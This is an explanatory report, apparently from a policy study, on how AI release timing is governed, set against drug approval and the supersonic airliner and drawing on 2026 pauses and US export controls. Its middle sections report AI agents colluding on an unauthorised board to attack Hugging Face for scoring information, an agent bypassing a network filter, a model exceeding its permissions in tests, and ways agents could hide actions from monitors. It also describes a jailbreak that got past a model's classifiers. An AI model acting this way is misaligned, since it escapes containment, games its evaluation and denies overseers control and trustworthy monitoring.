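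KarmActive's *Eight Healthy Babies Born Using Three-Person DNA* reports that NHS England set aside £8 million over five years for treatment, a modest sum. The delay was a greater loss, because some women must have become too old to benefit during the seven years between the development of the technique and the first licence. Britain's restrictions also applied only in Britain. A New York doctor used a related technique in Mexico, and his patient gave birth in April 2016, before the HFEA had licensed anyone.

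### Refusal through the budget

In 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a supersonic airliner, with the government paying most of the development cost. Boeing later won the contract. A supersonic aircraft makes a loud bang, or sonic boom, all along its supersonic path. In 1964 the government tested public reaction by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, producing up to eight booms a day for six months. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not live with the booms. Opponents also worried about airport noise and damage to the upper atmosphere, and many doubted that the aircraft would ever pay for itself.

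In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted against further funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner, and the Senate then did the same by 51 votes to 46, although President Nixon wanted the project to continue. The government had spent roughly $1 billion, and Boeing had not completed a prototype.

Congress had only refused to fund the airliner, not banned it. Boeing could have continued at its own expense, but private investors would not take the risk. Refusal was much easier for Congress than it would have been for a regulator, because members only had to decide that the money had better uses, without proving that the airliner was dangerous. Their decision did not bind other countries, and Britain and France went on to build Concorde. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 but never recovered its development costs, so the doubts about money were well founded.

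### Advice without power

Members of Congress disliked judging such projects with little expertise of their own. In 1972 Representative Chuck Mosher complained that they were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. That October Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to give it early indications of the good and bad effects new technologies might have.

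Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on the office's board. The board or the chair of any congressional committee could ask for a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. Government agencies had to hand over the information the office asked for. Its staff, limited to 143 employees for most of its last decade, worked with many outside experts and produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. These documents set out the options for Congress without recommending one.

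Both supporters and critics complained that the office was slow. A thorough study with outside review could take 18 months or more, and Congress had sometimes made its decision by then. Some Republicans also thought the office was biased, particularly after it questioned President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office's staff of trying to discredit that plan, but also praised the office's quality controls. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, defended the missile study as plainly correct.

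Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections after promising to shrink the government. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, Senate Republicans argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the Office of Technology Assessment's duties. Representative Ron Packard, who led the House effort to close the office, admitted that it had done good work but said other agencies did the same thing. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, saving about $21 million a year.

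The law that created the office is still in force, so Congress could revive it by funding it. In 2019 the House voted to provide $6 million, but the final budget included none. The office's nearest successor, a unit of the Government Accountability Office (which audits the government for Congress), carried out 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. The original office depended each year on money from the people it advised. It had no power to stop anything, and its board had equal numbers from each party, but this was not enough to protect it from powerful enemies.

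### What carries over to AI

The burden of proof is the easiest feature of drug approval to apply to AI. A law could bar Kestrel's developer from releasing the model outside the company until the developer has produced satisfactory evidence about its dangers and the regulator has explicitly approved the release. But a slow or understaffed regulator would then keep out good models too, and the argument over Peltzman's figures shows how hard it is to count products that never appeared.

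Deciding what the developer should prove is harder. A drug maker asks for permission to treat a particular disease with a particular dose, so the FDA can test whether the drug does what the maker claims. Kestrel can write letters, tutor children and look for security holes. A regulator could approve it for one purpose, such as summarising hospital records, but that would not stop a criminal from using the same model for something else. Testing for specific dangers, such as help with making a pathogen, avoids this problem but will miss any danger that nobody thought to list.

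We also learn less from trials about misuse than about side effects. Pfizer could learn from 43,000 volunteers how its vaccine would affect millions of other people, because no one would be trying to make the vaccine cause harm. But people who want to misuse Kestrel will look for a request that gets past its safeguards. A year without incidents among ordinary users is therefore weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

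The FDA approves a fixed formula, but Kestrel's developer might change the model every month, and customers can connect it to new tools that give it abilities it lacked when the regulator tested it. Requiring new approval for every change would be unworkable, and an approval of only the first version would soon be out of date. The HFEA's approach suits a changing product better, because the HFEA assesses the clinic's staff, skills and equipment as well as the technique. But it approved only 35 patients in about eight years. A regulator could not check hundreds of millions of AI users that way, but it might be able to check the few organisations that want early access to a dangerous ability.

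Physical limits also help both regulators. Patients eventually use up the remaining stock of a withdrawn drug, and a fertility clinic needs donated eggs and skilled staff. But copying Kestrel's weights costs almost nothing, so published weights don't run out.

The airliner is a closer comparison than medicine in one respect, because people under its path would have heard the boom even if they never flew on it. Likewise, a hospital whose network fails in an attack carried out with Kestrel may never have been a customer. A patient, by contrast, can accept a drug's risks in return for its benefits, and the HFEA's panel insisted that women understand the risks of mitochondrial donation before choosing it. Consent between the developer and its users leaves out third parties such as the hospital, which is a good reason for a public body to have a say.

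Congress ended the airliner project by withdrawing its funding. Governments mostly can't do the same with frontier models, because private investors pay for them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A government can decline to buy Kestrel for its own use, but it has no funding to withdraw from the project.

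Long reviews are also difficult because AI models are replaced quickly. Mitochondrial disease did not change during seven years of reviews, but Kestrel would be obsolete long before a review of that length ended, and even an 18-month study might describe a model that its developer had already replaced. An AI regulator can still be useful before it is complete. Almost all of the fifty precedents that Rosenbacke and colleagues collected, from football referees to stock-exchange trading halts, began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. American drug law also grew in steps, and 24 years passed between the requirement to prove safety and the requirement to prove that a drug works.

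## How have AI developers timed their own releases?

AI developers have also started with rules that each company set for itself. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing English, but it published the weights of only the smallest of four versions. The company worried that people would use the largest one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei led the research team that built the model while he was at OpenAI, according to techtrenches.dev, a software developer's blog that is very critical of him.

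OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, which gave researchers time to study each version before the next one came out. It's unclear whether the caution was justified, because the lack of misuse might mean either that the wait worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. OpenAI also didn't fully control the timing. In August, two computer science graduates published their own copy of the largest version.

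### Thresholds and the promise to stop

In 2023 companies began to write down in advance what would make them hold a model back. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. All three rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability that require stricter safeguards.

Suppose Kestrel's developer sets one threshold at the point where a model could give real help to a novice who wants to make a pathogen. The developer tests Kestrel during training and again before release, perhaps by comparing how far novices get with Kestrel and with only a search engine. If Kestrel clearly falls short of the threshold, the developer can release it with ordinary safeguards. If Kestrel reaches the threshold, or the tests can't rule that out, the developer can't release it until extra protections are ready,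 such as filters that block dangerous requests and better security against theft of the weights. A higher threshold might require protections before the company's staff use the model or train it further.

Requiring stricter protections need not delay a release. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping people make biological and similar weapons. It introduced the stricter protections and released the model on the same day.

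The decision is harder when a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing training in that case. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

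A serious argument for this change is that if a careful company stops and the others carry on, the world gets equally powerful models from people who took less care. Amodei also believes that a leading company can move its competitors towards safer practices, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

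A promise with this exception lapses just when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. It might also lapse most of the time, because a lead large enough to require a pause may be rare. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, based on Amodei's own account, that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart.

Version 3.0 relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. The AI blogger thezvi values the reports that several companies have published, because they often include things that embarrass the company. But thezvi suspects that an unwilling company could game any reporting requirement, and points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy California's AI safety law that is separate from its own policy. Even an honest report covers only the risks the company sees, and it does not oblige the company to stop.

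### Who stopped what in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless delayed several releases and training runs during 2026. These were the main ones:

| Delay | What the company held back | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Mythos | The model's skill at hacking | About four months |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run |
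| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | An agent got onto the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in tests | Open-ended when reported |
| Anthropic, November to January | The start of its next pre-training run | Precaution against theft and poor alignment | At least six weeks |

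When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it said the model was too good at finding and exploiting security holes for a general release. It first gave the model to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software. This differed from OpenAI's approach with GPT-2, which was to give everyone a weaker model before a stronger one.

Mythos is also the clearest case of a developer giving up time on the market. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". We have only Amodei's word for the size of that lead. The restriction was also not completely effective, since the same blog reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

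### OpenAI's agents and the two pauses

OpenAI's delays began after its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. The company did not notice the attack in time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored.

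Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A framework for deciding when to stop is of little use if a company takes a week to discover what its models have done.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and covered the training that prepares the latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

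Three weeks later, on 20 September, another agent got out during a training run. It bypassed a network filter and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training of its most capable models and much of their internal use.

This pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone who relied on the company's public statements would have thought the pause was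 still in force.

OpenAI seems to have used the time well. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents found, tightened its network restrictions and then resumed training.

The exercise also helped people outside the company. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. Brotli's programmers had corrected the error in February without knowing it was a security problem, and they had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them what its agents had found.

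It is less clear that OpenAI's defences were good enough by 1 October. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but there may still have been routes that took more effort. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, described several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI replied that it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified this. Their review took place earlier in the year, so it does not show that the October defences were bad, but it does mean that OpenAI relied on its own tests when it restarted.

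During the September pause, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model, to the public in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it had permission to do. Dropping the release probably cost OpenAI more than the 11-day pause, because customers would have been paying for the model within weeks. The decision is also decent evidence that a company's own tests can change a release date.

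### Anthropic's six weeks

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and that progress would "still seem fast". On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next pre-training run from November to January.

He said the delay was meant to protect the company's model weights from theft and to improve the alignment of its models. According to Mathur, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to this work and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing outside software with its own. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret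 without knowing how serious the issues were, but Amodei believes it is typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry, which would mean that companies that have not looked for such issues probably have thousands of them.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic did disclose incidents in the prospectus it had to file before it could sell shares to the public in the United States. Four of its models had reached real computer systems outside their test environments, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that a testing partner had left the internet connection on by mistake. These incidents do not contradict Amodei's statement, because protecting weights from thieves is a different problem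 from keeping a model inside its test environment, but they make it harder to see the delay as unnecessary.

The critics' best evidence comes from the same prospectus. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, on 26 October, described a delay to investors as a business risk. As techtrenches.dev points out, Anthropic said in the filing that it had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. This is almost certainly the delay Amodei later described, because the timing and the reason match closely. He presented it publicly as a responsible step towards a slower industry 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

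The blog also objects that Anthropic kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The delay affects a model that customers would not have had for months anyway. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, which hardly suggests that investors were alarmed. (Index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise is weak evidence of anything, as the blog concedes.)

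Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, to do what it thought was right. In November it was also holding back something it could have sold. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models because they did not yet meet its standards, and limited the internal use of another while testing continued. So the claim that Anthropic delayed only what nobody could see exaggerates.

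The earlier disclosure helps Amodei in one respect. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, so techtrenches.dev accepts that Anthropic did move something. But the disclosure undermines the impression that the November announcement was news.

### What the delays cost and what they bought

The prospectus is weaker evidence about whether delays cost Anthropic revenue. In it, Anthropic warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). But companies that plan to go public routinely list everything that might go wrong, as an expert on share offerings told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so the warning doesn't show that a delay actually reduced revenue.

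Anthropic can afford to delay a release. thezvi calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. It also keeps earning money from its existing models while it holds back the next one. Waiting mainly hurts the company if a competitor's new model reaches customers first. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because rivals are only months behind or ahead, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones.

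Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and wants a far longer slowdown than Amodei does. The figure is the median from a model that, in Lifland's view, slightly underestimates the effect. But the reasoning is sound, because Anthropic postponed one large run while continuing its research. Its staff can use any improvements to their methods when the run starts in January.

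The delay could still be useful. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and protect them properly, according to CBS News. If its new defences stop someone from stealing the next model, the six weeks will have been worth far more than three days. But that benefit depends on what Anthropic does with the time, and outsiders can see very little of that.

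### Who can check

Nobody outside Anthropic saw its original plan to begin the run in November, and outsiders may not see the run begin. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January, but Anthropic has not published a test that its defences must pass. techtrenches.dev concludes that the pause lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, and that Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory. OpenAI likewise chose for itself when to stop, tested its own repairs and restarted three weeks before it told the public.

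These decisions also don't bind the companies in the future. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. They include a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to develop a stronger one. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own beyond letting outside evaluators in, and that its business depends on using AI to build better AI. That reading may be slightly too harsh, since Anthropic postponed a training run without waiting for a competitor to do the same. Even so, investors have good reason to expect such delays to stay short.

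A company doesn't fully control its own timetable, because the US government can intervene, as it did in June when it ordered Anthropic to withdraw public access to Fable 5. But when the company does choose the date, it could make its choices much easier to check without any new law. Anthropic could publish when it plans to start each large training run and which tests its security must pass first. The evaluators who have begun working inside the company could then confirm whether it had kept to both. Anthropic would still be free to change the rules, as it changed its pledge to pause in February.

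## What have governments done about the timing of AI releases?

At the end of April 2026, six weeks before the US government moved against Fable 5, the White House asked Anthropic not to give any more organisations access to Mythos, a model that about 50 partners were using to find security holes in their own software. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which relies on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, gives two apparent reasons. Officials feared that the wrong people would get access to the model's hacking abilities. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government, which concerns the government's own access more than safety.

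No law gave the White House this power, and officials had not said how capable a model must be before they would step in. Transformer points out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. But the administration had already designated the company a supply chain risk, so Anthropic had good reason to avoid another dispute. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

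### The order Trump dropped and then signed

The White House then drafted an executive order, which President Trump was due to sign on 21 May, inviting developers to share new models with the government for up to 90 days before release. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) reports that objections from Silicon Valley stopped the order, even though it had no penalties for refusing and no licences. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, passed on the objections by phone in the hours before the ceremony. Trump said the order got in the way of America's lead over China.

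Lee concluded on 29 May that federal regulation of AI safety was on indefinite hold. Four days later, Trump signed an order nearly identical to the one that had been shelved (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). One difference was that the new order shortened a 90-day period to 30 days.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government could then choose those partners together.

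The 30 days therefore run before the first limited release. If Kestrel's developer wanted to give the model to a few banks on 1 May and to everyone in July, the government could have it from 1 April. This might not delay the public release at all.

The order also defines danger narrowly. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. If Kestrel could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers, it would fall outside the framework. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models specifically for the tests. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

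### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use. Anthropic gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners defending computer systems.

Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests connected with hacking. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests too, so that a classifier's mistakes would usually inconvenience programmers rather than let dangerous requests through. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups helped Anthropic spend thousands of hours attacking the safeguards to test them.

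Researchers at Amazon then found a way past them, known in the industry as a jailbreak. They prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of Amazon's report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

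The letter required an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. It did not tell Anthropic to shut down either model, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone worldwide.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, disputed the decision on several grounds:

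- The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered evidence only verbally.
- The jailbreak was narrow. It amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and it did not unlock hacking abilities in general.
- Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak.
- Probably no developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by anyone.

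The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process that was set out in law and based on technical facts.

The Commerce Department eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June it restored access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

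### Was the suspension justified?

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests from programmers. How much the classifier improves safety depends on how dangerous the technique was, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that it was hardly dangerous. The company tested eight other models, including its own small and older Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit.

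Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing the danger down. The government has told its side mainly through Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). (The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the White House, which Kessler would neither confirm nor deny.)

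When asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing unit. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see which finding justified an emergency order on a Friday evening, though the government may have known something it could not publish. CAISI could clear up much of this by stating what it tested and when.

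The suspension harmed security as well as business. Gizmodo reported that critics complained it stopped American security professionals from using the models for defence. Even the partners who had been using Mythos 5 to repair important software lost access to it for two weeks.

Still, the episode showed that the US government can cut off worldwide access to a hosted frontier model in an evening, at least when the developer obeys. It could not have done this if Anthropic had published the weights.

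### An export rule used as a recall

The government used the "is-informed" letter, a tool it had built for other purposes. Each letter is a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China.

Bloomberg made the letter to Anthropic public on 16 June by publishing its text. The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

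The argument is weakest on whether using Fable counts as exporting it. Someone in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives an answer, but not the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as something other than an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members think it lacks that power now.

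The best reply is that distillation lets a rival get part of the technology from Fable's answers alone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under the rules for ordinary programs, showing a foreigner in the United States the finished program does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The article argues that there is no reason to be stricter about distillation.

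The regulation about military intelligence is also a poor fit for a ban on all foreigners. It might justify keeping Fable from China's security services, a concern that Mayer Brown accepts has a factual basis in the model's reported abilities, but it is a much weaker justification for keeping Fable from a Canadian paralegal. According to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not have restricted chatbot access at all.

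Anthropic had few good ways to appeal. It could apply for the licence or ask the department to reconsider. Under export regulations, such appeals generally go to the under secretary, Kessler, whose superior had signed the letter. The 2018 act also exempts export-control decisions from the main statute companies use to challenge federal agencies in court. That leaves narrower arguments, such as that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

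Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made that argument when it sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so judges may never have to decide whether using an AI model is an export. The next developer to receive such a letter would then face the same uncertainty.

Kessler told Congress that an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Speed is valuable in a real emergency. But an official who can act alone within hours, on evidence the company hasn't seen, will sometimes be wrong, and in this case the correction took 18 days.

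### How voluntary is the voluntary system?

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It had shown officials what the models could do, and it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the following weeks.

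OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best product for two weeks, which must have made the request harder to refuse. In July, when a congressman asked how the government could get the next laboratory to cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew the export bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the path in Trump's order. So although the order disclaims mandatory licensing, a developer that declines to take part risks a letter like Anthropic's.

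Anthropic cooperated more afterwards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued work the company was already doing. The commitments are sensible, and other developers could usefully adopt them. But the government negotiated them in private with one company, which was in a weak position to bargain without its main product.

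The administration turned to a gentler approach on 29 September, when Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection. The companies are to monitor their models during training and use, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An external auditor then examines the controls, and a committee of the company's board reviews the reports from the auditor and the internal team.

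Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It has no legal force. Eastland pointed out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that several of the companies had already promised outside evaluation. Eastland also saw a real change of attitude, because administration officials had been suspicious of the groups best placed to do these evaluations, and Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as pseudoscience.

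The accord's main weakness on release timing is that none of its four layers requires anyone to delay a release. An auditor could find that Kestrel's controls had failed and report this to the board committee, and the company could still release Kestrel the next morning without breaking its commitments. The accord does say that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

To follow this up, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and including the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The force adopted a charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and it must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, around the beginning of February.

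The first deadlines came from a meeting between officials and the companies on 3 December. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor and form its internal team by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls and will "aim" to have had a board committee review their compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These dates make it possible to check whether the companies act, but there is no stated penalty for missing them.

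### What other governments can do

Other governments have quite different powers, and the ones with the most law behind them have not always aimed it at the same dangers.

| Authority | Get information | Test a model | Delay or block a release | Recall a model | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | By request | If the developer agrees | By persuasion | By persuasion | Mythos in April, GPT-5.6 in June |
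| US Commerce Department | By request | If the developer agrees | By requiring export licences, on disputed grounds | The same | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for up to 18 days |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Can demand it | Yes | Yes, for services to the public | Can suspend a service | Routine since 2023 |
| European Commission | Can demand it | Can demand access | No advance approval, but can restrict sales | Yes, within the EU | Enforcement powers began in August 2026, with no recall reported |
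| UK AI Security Institute | By request | If the developer agrees | No | No | Regular testing |
| California | Can demand reports | No | No | No | Reports since January 2026 |
| New York | Can demand reports | No | No | No | Law takes effect in January 2027 |

### China's filing system

China comes closest to approving AI products before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. Provincial officials examine the application, then the national office does. The regulator can also order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

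The system delays releases. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, when the regulator let through the first group of chatbots. The process has since become more routine, and by the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

The tests come from a 2024 technical document, whose approach a national standard has since continued. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and checks a sample of the answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a second set of questions and no more than 5% of a third set, which are harmless. Without that last limit, a chatbot could pass by refusing to discuss anything difficult.

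But most of the risks on the list concern content, such as material that threatens the state, discriminates against a group or infringes someone's rights. A chatbot could avoid all of these and still be excellent at hacking into computer networks. If Kestrel were Chinese, the regulator would have far more power over its public launch than the White House has over an American model's, but it would mostly use that power to check for content risks rather than hacking ability.

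The rules also don't cover several of the most important decisions. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering such a service. Kestrel's developer could therefore train the model and have it work on a successor without filing anything. It is also unclear whether the filing rules would stop the developer from publishing the weights for people abroad.

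### The European Union and Britain

The European Union's AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval but gives them duties, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level that leading models passed some time ago. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

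Suppose the Commission became worried about Kestrel a month after its European launch. It could demand documents and then access to the model, so that its own or outside experts could evaluate it. If the experts found serious and well-supported grounds for concern, the Commission could require the developer to reduce the risk. It could also make the developer restrict Kestrel in Europe, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refused could face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but could challenge it in the EU's courts.

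This is close to what Anthropic asked for in June, a process set out in law, but it's likely to be slow. Under the code of practice that most leading American developers have signed, a company generally sends the Commission its safety report at about the time it puts the model on the market, so officials start reading the report at about the time customers start using the model. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Nobody yet knows whether the Commission would act within days if it had to.

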